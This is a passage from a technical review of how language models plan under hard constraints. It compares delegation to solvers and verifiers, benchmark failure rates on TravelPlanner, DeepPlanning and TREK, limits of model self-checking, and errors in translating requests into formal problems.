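The delegation rule shows when such a gain is worth paying for. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, COOPA solved 65.3% of the problems, compared with 61.1% for the simpler OR-LLM-Agent. On a sample of 30 problems, COOPA cost 13.8 cents per problem and OR-LLM-Agent cost 2.0 cents. The gain of 4.2 percentage points is worth the extra 11.8 cents if a wrong answer costs more than about $2.80. With GPT-5.2, however, the repeated drafting didn't improve accuracy, so it wouldn't be worth paying for no matter how much a wrong answer cost.

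### Where to make the decision

A developer can leave the decision to the model that writes the plan, give it to a separate router, or write a fixed rule such as "test every request with a budget".

The same request can be easy for one model and hard for another, which is the case for letting the model decide when it needs help. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's awareness of its own uncertainty should control when it uses tools. Without this awareness, a model will call tools it doesn't need, skip ones it does, and misjudge how far to trust the results. The software around the model then has to rely on the type of request, which they call "flying blind". They write mainly about factual questions and web search, but planning requests of the same type, such as two trips with the same budget, can also differ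 greatly in difficulty.

Deciding request by request works only if the model's confidence differs between its right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which requests need help. In a simulation with a fairly typical confidence signal, reducing errors from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the correct answers. Unnecessary delegation does less harm than withholding a correct answer, because a call to a good solver wastes a few cents but still produces a plan. The section "Whether models recognize when they need help" covers how well models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones in practice.

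An overconfident model fails without warning because it never requests help. A model can also rely too much on a tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) tested this with a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their connections. Agents built on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave the same answer as the tool at least 96% of the time. The larger agent lost more accuracy by doing so because it had better options that it didn't use. An agent with 1.5 billion parameters disagreed with the tool more often, but this made its answers worse. A model that relies too much on a planning solver won't detect when the returned plan ignores something the traveller asked for.

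A separate router can decide whether to hand off a request before the model starts planning. Hendrickx and colleagues list other advantages of a separate router, including that it works with any model and makes clear why the system declined. But a router that uses only the request often misses requests that a particular model gets wrong. It can catch more of them if it also uses the model's confidence, provided that confidence is informative. Routers can also misclassify requests. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the system misclassified the problem type most often on the smallest ordering puzzles, perhaps because their short texts contained fewer clues. A router built around GPT-4's weaknesses would also send a solver requests that newer models can easily handle.

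Some routers are tuned to meet a spending target. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model hands its most uncertain steps to a larger one. *ReDAct* used 100 trial runs to set the uncertainty threshold so that the larger model would get about five calls per run. This makes costs predictable, but a request where a mistake would be serious gets no more help than any other.

A fixed rule makes the same mistakes every time. A rule that tests the plan for every request with a budget wastes tests on trips the model would have planned correctly, and it misses a traveller who mentions no budget but has to be home by six. Developers can find such gaps by reading the rule, which is much harder with a model's judgement. The waste is also small if tests are cheap. At one cent each, testing 90 good plans costs 90 cents, less than almost any booking mistake. A rule that sends every request to a solver is riskier,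 because a faulty translation of the request can replace a good plan with a bad one.

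## How often unaided plans break hard constraints

Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on *p*₀, the chance that the model's own plan is correct. *p*₀ varies with the model and the request, and it has risen quickly since 2024, so no single figure applies to every case. The reason a plan fails also matters because, for example, a solver can't supply a missing opening time and a verifier can't find a cheaper hotel.

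### TravelPlanner in 2024 and 2026

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known failure rate. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and graduate students wrote a valid plan for each, so every request has a solution. When GPT-4-Turbo had to look up flights, rooms and restaurants itself, it met all the hard and commonsense constraints on only 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests. When it was given all the information, it met them on 4.4%, which is the baseline used in the verifier and solver studies.

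Those figures are now out of date. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) reported success rates on the 180 validation requests of 91.7% when the system had to look up the information and 94.4% when the information was supplied. But the model in this system has outside help. It plans transport, rooms, meals and attractions separately, and the system then checks the combined cost, records combinations that break the budget and requests new ones. The paper used fairly old language models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In its own runs with the information supplied, ordinary prompting methods succeeded on at most 7% of requests, so most of the gain must have come from the structure around the model.

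Newer models do much better without that structure. Wizwand's leaderboard *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)* lists 38.7% for GPT-5-Chat with a plain prompt and 59.3% for the best agent system built on the same model, both from April 2026. These numbers are only a rough guide because Wizwand is an aggregator. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports 52.7% on the test requests for a team of agents built on a trained model with only 8 billion parameters. Direct planning has improved about ninefold since GPT-4-Turbo but remains far below the 90% or more that GPT-4 reached with Z3 in 2024.

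### DeepPlanning

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) is a harder benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The model acts as an agent, calling functions to look up trains, hotels, products and coupons, with up to 400 calls per task.

For travel, the agent has to write a schedule accurate to the minute, with every cost itemized. One sample plan covers a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people. It has 28 timed entries, including a 12-minute taxi ride to the hotel and a 23-minute wait for a museum to open, and it costs 2,923 yuan.

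A language model converts each itinerary into a fixed format, and ordinary code then scores it in two ways. The first score measures general feasibility in eight areas, such as opening hours, travel times and correct totals. An area counts only if the plan passes every check in it. The second score is 1 if the plan meets all of the traveller's own requirements and 0 otherwise. A plan is fully correct only if both scores are perfect.

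In shopping, the code compares the agent's cart with the one correct cart, which is usually the cheapest after discounts. A cart can stay within budget and still fail because a different coupon would have saved more. The shopping results therefore measure how well the agent optimizes as well as whether it meets hard constraints.

The table gives percentages from the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page, as revised in March 2026.

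| Model | General feasibility | All of the traveller's requirements met | Fully correct trips | Fully correct carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 86.1 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

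With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 scored 88.5 for general feasibility, but only 35.0% of its trips were fully correct. It made about 224 function calls per trip. Without reasoning, it almost never produced a correct trip.

Some of the failures in the January shopping results may have been due to errors in the benchmark. The March revision changed several tasks and corrected wrong reference answers, and GPT-5.2's score rose from 54.2% to 61.4%.

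### Why an 88% score can mean 35% correct plans

Suppose a plan has to meet 20 constraints and the model meets each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Almost two thirds of the plans fail, even though the model meets 19 out of 20 constraints on average. To get 90% of the plans right, it would have to meet each constraint about 99.5% of the time.

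This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. With an average pass rate of 95% per constraint, the share of fully correct plans could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It would be 95% if all the failures fell on the same 5% of requests, and 0% if they were spread as evenly as possible, so that each plan broke exactly one constraint.

In DeepPlanning, the share of trips a model gets fully correct depends on how its mistakes are spread across trips, as well as on its average scores. If the eight areas of general feasibility were equally hard and independent of each other and of the traveller's requirements, GPT-5.2 would get 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31%, of its trips fully correct. It got 35.0%, so its failures were spread across trips almost as if they were independent. The same calculation gives 24% for Claude Opus 4.6, which got 61.5% right. Its averages were slightly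 lower than GPT-5.2's, but its mistakes were concentrated in fewer trips.

GPT-5.2's failed trips missed about 1.4 of the eight areas on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's missed about 2.9. A verifier could stop both models' failed trips from reaching a traveller. Trips with only one or two faults may be easier to repair, although fixing one part of a schedule can easily break another.

A developer choosing a model should therefore look at the share of fully correct plans. GPT-5.2 has the better average score in travel planning, but it would give a traveller a faulty itinerary much more often.

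### Tests from the second half of 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly three times as many trips right as Claude Opus 4.5, so even a result from January 2026 can be badly out of date. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is the most informative newer test, with 533 solvable travel requests and 267 impossible ones. Code does all the scoring, and the researchers confirmed that every request could receive a perfect score.

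GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests. The median across the 15 models was 6.6%, but most of the others were open or smaller models, and no Claude model was tested.

Unlike GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-5.6 failed mainly on needs that the request only implied. For example, a request might mention that the group includes elderly people without listing what they need from a hotel. TREK has a fixed table of suitable facilities for each type of traveller, and GPT-5.6's bookings did not meet its requirements on 53.7% of the requests with such needs. The model satisfied each of the stated and practical constraints, such as the budget and travel times, on at least 86.7% of the tasks where they applied.

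That is partly a disagreement about what travellers want. A sensible hotel would still fail if the useful facility it offers isn't in the table. The 46.2% therefore understates how often GPT-5.6 meets the constraints a traveller states. Those are also the constraints a developer could most easily give to a verifier or solver.

Neither TREK nor DeepPlanning has results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Both models appear in *MobilePA-Bench* (August 2026), a test of assistants that plan tasks on a phone, where GPT-6 Astra came first with 76.9%. That test scores the use of tools, memory, skills and helper agents, so it doesn't show how often a plan meets every hard constraint. The failure rates above describe models from the first half of 2026 or slightly later. The newest models probably do better, but the causes of failure are likely to change more slowly than the rates.

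### Wrong totals

A model can break a budget by adding up the costs incorrectly, but working out how many times to count each cost is often harder than the addition. In the Nanjing plan, the train fare is per person, the hotel charges per room, and one taxi is enough for all three people. A model that multiplies the taxi fare by three will get the wrong total even if its arithmetic is correct. Zhang and colleagues also found agents that looked up a price of 100 yuan and then wrote 150 in the itinerary.

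A verifier catches these mistakes if it recalculates the total from the prices in the database. Recalculating from the itinerary would repeat the wrong 150.

A plan's costs can be added up correctly and still exceed the budget, in which case the planner has to find a cheaper plan. Xie and colleagues made this difficult by basing each budget on the cost of a student's plan. Even with all the prices in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo kept within budget on only 37% of the easiest requests and 25% of the hardest. When a budget is that tight, a solver that searches for a cheaper plan is more useful than a verifier that repeatedly rejects plans that are over budget.

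### Losing track of the state

In other plans, each step changes what is possible next, and the model has to keep track of the result. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested this with the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. Four models each tried 50 puzzles without being able to run code.

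The best result was 30%, from GPT-5-Thinking with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search method. Many of the failures were illegal moves, which suggests that the models had lost track of where the tiles were. The models often presented these invalid sequences as solutions, so a user would have had no warning.

Giving GPT-5-Thinking up to three more attempts with feedback raised its success rate to 68%. Each new attempt started from the last legal position, and the prompt explained the previous error and gave the length of the shortest solution. Each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

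Schepanowski and Ling then gave the model a list of legal moves at each turn, so it didn't have to work out which moves were legal. It also saw the current board and its previous move, and chose a move from the list. None of the four models solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

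Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the board. The set-up probably exaggerates the problem, though. A model that sees only its last move can't tell whether it visited a position five moves ago, and GPT-5-Thinking solved up to 30% of the puzzles when it could write the whole sequence at once. The experiment still shows that a list of legal moves is a poor substitute for search. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal, so a simple search program can solve any of them almost instantly.

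*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler task. The player stands at one end of a straight corridor, with a box somewhere ahead and the goal at the far end. The player only needs to keep moving in the same direction, so the difficulty is getting the number of moves right. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B all became much less accurate once the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

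Monti and colleagues explain the decline by the same compounding of errors described earlier. If a model has a chance *p* of miscounting at each square, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability (1 − *p*)^ℓ. When *p* is 2%, this probability is 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100.

GPT-5-mini also received a classical planner and correct PDDL rules, so it only had to describe the corridor. This helped modestly. Just 7 of the 320 runs had syntax errors. In most of the other failures, the planner found a valid solution for a corridor of the wrong length because the model had miscounted the squares.

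When a model loses track of the state, a solver helps only if it receives the correct starting state. A verifier will also catch an illegal step if it has that starting state. In SokoBench, a short program that read the map and counted the squares would have removed the main source of error. A travel application can copy bookings and times from its database so that the model doesn't have to retype them.

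The 25-move figure isn't a general limit on language models. The study capped its models at about 33,000 tokens, which they often hit on long corridors. The stronger models in the competition tests wrote valid plans of more than 500 steps.

### Facts that nobody looked up

Some constraints appear only in the data. A traveller may not know that a flight has two seats left when they ask for four, or that a museum closes on the day they want to visit. Zhang and colleagues studied 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found 107 violations of such implicit constraints, 86 of them in travel. Agents also skipped lookups, particularly of travel times between attractions, and did so more often when a trip had more stops.

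In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo also often failed to record the flight data it needed in TravelPlanner. A seven-day trip required four flight searches, but the model recorded the results of only 0.8 on average. Even when the prompt included every room's minimum stay, its plans met that requirement only about a third of the time.

The remedy depends on whether the model lacked the fact or ignored it. If it ignored a room's minimum stay, a verifier with access to the room data will catch the mistake. If nobody looked up a museum's opening hours, a solver will treat the museum as always open, and a verifier will have no hours to check the plan against. The application can prevent this by automatically fetching opening hours and remaining seats for every place in a draft plan.

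Timetables don't list the implied needs in TREK. An application can guess that an elderly traveller needs a lift, but asking is safer and takes only one question.

### Choices that affect each other

The most common failures Zhang and colleagues counted in the 140 runs involved the plan as a whole, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. They included overlapping activities, days that didn't connect, and carts that missed the best combination of products and coupons. Each choice looked reasonable alone, but a more expensive product, for instance, can make the whole cart cheaper by qualifying it for a discount.

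Xie and colleagues tested a simple program on TravelPlanner that always chose the cheapest option. It met all the stated requirements for 31.8% of the test requests, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo with full information, but none of its plans met both the stated and the commonsense requirements.

An electricity grid is an extreme case because changing the output of one power station affects flows throughout the network. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked models to meet demand at the lowest cost by setting the generators and voltages on grids with 14, 30 and 118 connection points. Each generator and voltage had to stay within its limits, and power had to balance at every connection point.

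All the models met about 55% to 60% of the constraints, but nearly all of the constraints they met were limits on single values. On the two smaller grids, the models kept almost every generator and voltage within its range, while power balanced at no more than 12% of the connection points before any extra training. For the largest general-purpose and reasoning models, that share was about 1% or less. A model can satisfy a limit on one value by picking a number inside the range, but the balance equations require all the values to fit together.

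A more detailed prompt made almost no difference. Training on correct solutions improved the format of the answers and brought their numbers closer to the correct ones, but hardly changed the share of constraints met.

The models were open, had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and worked without tools, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. Bernier and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures calculation, and few people would solve such equations without a calculator either. Still, the test separates two kinds of constraint that an average score combines. A travel budget partly resembles the second kind, because every booking changes how much money is left for the others.

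Solvers are most useful when fixing one conflict can create another, since they handle all the constraints together and can undo an early choice that causes problems later. A verifier can report that two activities overlap, but moving one of them may make the traveler miss a restaurant booking or a train connection, and the model may need many rounds to find a schedule that works.

### Requests that have no solution

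In TREK, GPT-5.6 rejected 97.0% of the 267 impossible requests and named the right cause, whereas earlier tests suggested that models rarely recognize such requests. Several poor planners did almost as well. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, planned only 4.9% of the solvable trips correctly but recognized 91.0% of the impossible ones. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, recognized 23.2%.

The type of impossibility probably explains much of the difference. A third of these requests named a hotel, attraction or type of car that didn't exist in the required cities, and another third required a direct flight between two cities that had none. An agent can find either problem with a search. Only the remaining third, where the budget was below the lowest possible cost, required reasoning about the whole trip. Qi and colleagues also made refusal an expected answer, whereas a model asked only for a plan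 may write one anyway.

In a block-stacking problem, by contrast, the goal can be unreachable by any sequence of actions even if every object exists and every action is legal at some point. No single lookup reveals this. Travel requests can be impossible in the same way, for example if three museums are each open during the trip but no order of visits fits all three.

Better information is enough to fix a missing flight or a nonexistent hotel. But when the constraints conflict only in combination, the application needs a complete solver, because a verifier can't prove that no plan exists.

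## Whether a model can check its own plan

An external verifier is expensive mainly because somebody has to write it. If a language model could test plans reliably, including its own, developers could skip that work. The model might also notice problems that no developer had thought to encode, such as a long walk for someone who can't climb stairs. Kambhampati's group lets a model judge only style in its verifier loop and leaves the hard constraints to programs. That division makes sense only if models test plans badly. (Judging a finished plan differs from predicting success before planning, which the section "Whether models recognize when they need help" covers.)

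A model that can't write a valid plan may also fail to recognize an invalid one, even though checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that complexity theory describes how many steps a good algorithm needs, and a trained model may not follow that algorithm. If the model mostly recalls similar text, checking may be no easier for it than finding. When GPT-4 criticized graph colourings, for example, it mentioned connections that didn't exist and often missed the real conflict.

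Later studies suggest that the argument from complexity is partly right. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models judged the steps of difficult mathematical solutions more accurately than they wrote them. A judge that accepted every step would match the writer's score, so this is a fairly easy standard to beat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine tasks and found that checking helped more with Sudoku and logic problems than with factual questions, where judging an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving one. A travel plan needs both kinds of checking. The total cost can be checked by calculation, but recognizing that 15 minutes is too short for a visit to the Toronto Islands requires factual knowledge.

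### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan for each problem and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. It tried again until it accepted a plan or reached 15 rounds. It solved 55 problems this way, compared with 40 in a single attempt and 88 when the validator VAL judged the plans.

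Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid, and GPT-4 accepted 54 of those. It also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, but that figure exaggerates how often it accepts a bad plan. When GPT-4 caught a bad plan, it wrote a new one and the old one was no longer counted, whereas a bad plan it missed ended the loop and stayed in the count.

Stechly and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 judge a fixed set of 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 18.6% of the invalid ones and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones. They also ran the loop on four tasks, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

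| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier that names the first error | Resampling, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In the last column, GPT-4 got the same prompt every time, without criticism or a record of earlier attempts, and a sound verifier stopped the process at the first correct answer. This worked slightly better than detailed feedback on two of the four tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from having many attempts and a reliable check. The clear exception is Blocksworld, where naming the first error helped.

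Self-critique lowered the score on three tasks. In a separate test on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, so the self-critique loop usually discarded a correct answer and continued to a worse one.

Travel plans were no easier to judge. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 judge a balanced set of TravelPlanner itineraries. Their accuracy was 45.5% and 48.9%, about chance. On fitness plans, which had fewer overlapping constraints, they scored 84% and 82%.

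### The limit set by a faulty checker

Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's plans are valid, and a checker accepts valid plans with probability *t* and invalid ones with probability *f*. Then a fraction *pt* of all plans are valid and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*f* are invalid and accepted. The share of accepted plans that are valid is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the 2023 experiment, 54 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved were valid (59%), so a user who trusted its approval would have had a bad plan about two times in five.

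An answer that a model approves is more likely to be right than an unchecked one only if the model accepts a larger share of valid answers than of invalid ones. GPT-4 did not meet this condition in graph colouring. It accepted 4.2% of the valid answers and 6.5% of the invalid ones, so an answer it approved was less likely to be right than an unchecked one.

Retrying doesn't change the share of accepted plans that are wrong, just as it didn't for the incomplete verifier described earlier. Each attempt yields an accepted plan with probability *a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so the chance of having an accepted plan after *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With GPT-4's Blocksworld rates and *p* = 0.4, 45% of users have an accepted plan after one attempt and 95% after five. A quarter of those plans are wrong in both cases, so the share of all users with a wrong plan rises from 11% to 24%.

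If *f* = 0, every accepted plan is valid, however bad the planner is. A low *t* then only means that the planner needs more attempts or never gets a plan accepted. For hard constraints, a checker that sometimes rejects good plans is therefore much safer than one that sometimes accepts bad ones.

The formula overestimates how often real loops succeed, because problems differ in difficulty. It predicts valid plans for about 75% of Blocksworld problems after 15 attempts, but GPT-4 reached 55%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain why, using programming tasks with incomplete tests. The problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong, so the share of passing programs that are correct falls as attempts continue. Even if computing cost nothing, the best number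 of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if the harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a right one.

### Telling the model how to check

The 2023 study did not prescribe how GPT-4 should check plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gave models from October 2024 much stricter instructions. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, determine whether they held, and write out the resulting state, which is roughly what VAL does.

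Gemini 1.5 Pro produced these percentages of valid plans:

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

For the first self-critique figure, the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. Self-critique without voting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the smaller Blocksworld problems from 68.0% to 89.5%.

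Almost all of the gain depended on the instructions. In another test with up to seven blocks, self-critique raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5% with the full instructions, but only to 57.5% when the prompt just asked the model to reason through the plan. So the GPT-4 experiments probably understated how well self-checking can work.

This is the best evidence against the older conclusion, but the prompt contained the domain's rules in PDDL, and anyone who has those can run VAL, which is more reliable and takes less compute. The version with voting needed about 14 model calls per problem, and its most common error was still accepting invalid plans.

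### Reasoning models as judges

GPT-5 needed much less guidance to judge plans accurately. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), it judged plans from PlanBench at low reasoning effort, and 99.59% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-4o scored 80.37%, mostly because it rejected about a third of the valid plans. The published rates imply that GPT-5 accepted only about 0.5% of the invalid plans. With such a judge, if half of a planner's plans are valid, 99.5% of the accepted plans are valid, but if only 5% are valid, the figure drops to about 92%.

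GPT-5 also did better when it judged plans directly than when it translated them for a model checker. With translation, 6.87% of cases gave no usable answer, and 95.89% of the remaining verdicts were right.

Some models, then, can now test short plans with clearly stated rules. But PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have only a few blocks, while some of the competition plans described earlier run to more than 500 steps, and a judge has to keep track of the state through every step. GPT-5 was also judging the benchmark's plans, which is easier than judging its own if a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

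Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own mistakes. Checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from a different family of models. Reasoning training increased the gap. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers, compared with at most 2% for the older Qwen2.5. The remaining mistakes are ones the first check missed, so a second check by the same model will probably miss many of them too.

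*SETS* (2025) measured this on the trip and meeting tasks from Natural Plan. The last column in the table applies the formula above to the paper's figures.

| Task and model | Valid before checking | Own invalid plans accepted | Valid among accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 6% | 93% |
| Trips, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 28% | 92% |
| Meetings, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 18% | 76% |
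| Meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 34% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a far better planner than the older model, but it missed a larger share of its own errors. On trip planning, these effects cancelled out, so a plan it approved was no more likely to be correct than one the older model approved. Self-checking still helped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 90% of the trips after two rounds of correcting itself. But the same procedure lowered its score on a set of maths problems that it already got right 94.8% of the time, because most of the answers it flagged as wrong were right.

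A judge model from another company may help if it interprets the request differently. GPT-5-mini, for example, would probably approve GPT-5 trip plans that misread travel days, because it misreads them the same way. La Malfa and colleagues, who used GPT-5-mini to grade plans, called this kind of judging difficult and "potentially, ill-posed".

There is less evidence on the models of 2026. In *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna checked mathematical formulations of a drone delivery problem, not finished schedules. It accepted 1 of 34 invalid formulations and rejected 4 of 39 valid ones, mostly over requirements the task hadn't set. This is a good result, but with only 34 invalid cases, the true false-acceptance rate could easily be several times higher.

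### Verifiers that learn

Developers can also train a separate program to judge plans. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for plans that chain software tools together. In one example, the plan swaps two images, sending a poster to the tool meant for a chart and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Each step looks fine alone, and the mistake shows only in the connections between steps.

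One system uses a graph neural network as the verifier, trained on correct plans and on copies damaged by swapping a tool or removing steps. The network scores the whole plan and marks the steps and connections most likely to be wrong. If the score is low, the language model may edit only the marked places, and the system keeps the edit only if the score rises.

On one set of tasks, the learned verifier raised GPT-4o's share of correct plans from 34.2% to 43.8%, while having GPT-4o revise its own plans lowered it to 31.2%. On a set of everyday tasks such as shopping, the verifier raised the share from 72.8% to 78.8%, and self-revision lowered it to 48.2%. A plan counted as correct only if it matched a reference plan exactly, so some of the plans marked wrong may have worked. The verifier learned to recognize plausible tool chains but did not check budgets or timetables. Its *f* isn't zero,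 and nobody can read its rules to find the gaps.

Training can also improve a language model's own judgement. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that, after practice, small models became much better at judging their own solutions and those of other models.

A learned verifier can even be sound if it is cautious enough. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves this for puzzles such as the farmer crossing a river with a wolf and a goat. The verifier starts with a list of only the moves that the puzzle states are legal, and it accepts a solution only if every move in it is on the list. When it is told that it has rejected a correct solution, it adds the missing moves. It never accepts a bad solution, and since each mistake adds at least one legal move to the list, it can't make more mistakes than there are legal moves. In the formula, *f* is zero from the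 start and *t* grows with experience. But training the verifier still requires a reliable way to tell which rejected solutions were correct.

### Where a program is still needed

Models can test plans for small problems with explicit rules, contrary to the old claim that they can't. This ability matters less in practice than it seems to, because those are the problems for which a verifier is easiest to write. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found in October 2026 that the most common failure in their tests was an action whose preconditions didn't hold. They advise developers to block such actions with a validator, which catches them with almost no computation.

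For trips and meetings, the claim holds in a weaker form. A model's check removes many bad plans, but in the Gemini results roughly one approved plan in ten was still wrong. That is too many for an expensive trip when a few lines of code could check the budget and times.

Models are most useful as judges of requirements that nobody can write code to check. *U-Define* (2026) uses a model checker for the user's hard constraints and a language model to rate how well a plan fits softer preferences. A model could also look for the commonsense faults that a program misses. Only 8 of the 44 GPT-4-Turbo itineraries that met TravelPlanner's stated constraints were fully correct. If a judge spotted the remaining faults as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash spotted errors in its own meeting plans, it would approve about 7 of the correct itineraries and 12 of the faulty ones. The share of correct itineraries would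 rise from 18% before judging to 38% of those approved, so a traveller would still have to read an approved itinerary carefully before paying for it.

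## Whether the formal problem matches the request

A solver's guarantee covers only the problem it receives. Suppose a language model translates the trip with the 400-dollar budget for a solver but includes one hotel night instead of two. The solver then calculates the cost of flight A with hotel X as 180 + 110 + 30 = 320 dollars and accepts the plan. The real trip costs 430 dollars, which is 30 over budget, even though the solver made no error.

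This error may go unnoticed if the solver happens to return the right answer. With the error, flight A with hotel Y also looks affordable, at 290 dollars instead of its real price of 370. If the application asks for the cheapest trip that includes the museum, the solver returns A with Y, which is correct. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which a formal model didn't match the request but its numerical answer was correct by coincidence. A test that checks only the answer would pass the faulty program, which would then return the same trip for a traveller with a budget of 350 dollars, who couldn't afford it.

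Let *F* be the set of plans that meet the real request and *G* the set that meet the formal problem. A sound solver returns a plan from *G*, so the plan is certain to be right only if every member of *G* is also in *F*. Here *F* contains only A with Y, while *G* also contains A with X. *G* can also be too small. If the formal problem includes the cost of three nights, even A with Y appears to cost 450 dollars, and the solver reports that no trip exists although A with Y meets the request.

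The Logic-LM experiments showed that sending error messages back to the model rarely reveals such mistranslations. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) attributes only 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors. On one set of complex problems it cites, the solver could solve 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, but only 0.5% of the programs described the right problem.

### Describing a problem can be harder than solving it

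The case for solvers assumes that describing a problem is easier than solving it. In *Reality Check*, first posted in 2025, Amonkar and colleagues tested this by having six models attempt the same problems both by writing the answer directly and by writing a program to find it, in either ordinary Python or code for Z3. The test used 100 problems from each of four datasets, covering calendars, multi-city trips, meetings and logic puzzles. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

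The four reasoning models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, did worse as formalizers in 12 of 16 comparisons. The other two models did worse in 4 of 8. These figures add up to 16 of 24, but the abstract gives 15. Formalizing was consistently worse on the trips, which were the hardest problems.

Hao and colleagues reached success rates above 90% on TravelPlanner with Z3, but their prompt contained handwritten code for nearly every kind of constraint. The prompts in the *Reality Check* showed only the format of the answer, so the models had to invent the encoding themselves and had many more chances to get it wrong.

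Formalizing also got much worse as the number of constraints grew. Amonkar and colleagues left out the easy calendar problems and compared the fifth of the problems with the most constraints with the fifth with the fewest. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the Python programs succeeded less than half as often on the group with more constraints.

Errors compound across constraints when a model writes a formal description of a problem, just as they do in direct planning, even though the description grows slowly. If a model states each constraint correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it describes a problem with 40 constraints correctly about 45% of the time.

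Revision fixed most of the crashes and many of the cases where the program found no plan. It did not fix wrong plans, because a program that returns one appears to have worked. The researchers examined 80 examples by hand and found that most of the errors in meaning were misstated constraints. In one case, the program treated the start of a time slot as its end. For Qwen3, misstated constraints made up 95% of these errors, though that figure comes from at most 40 examples. Missing constraints were much rarer.

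### Programs that already contain the answer

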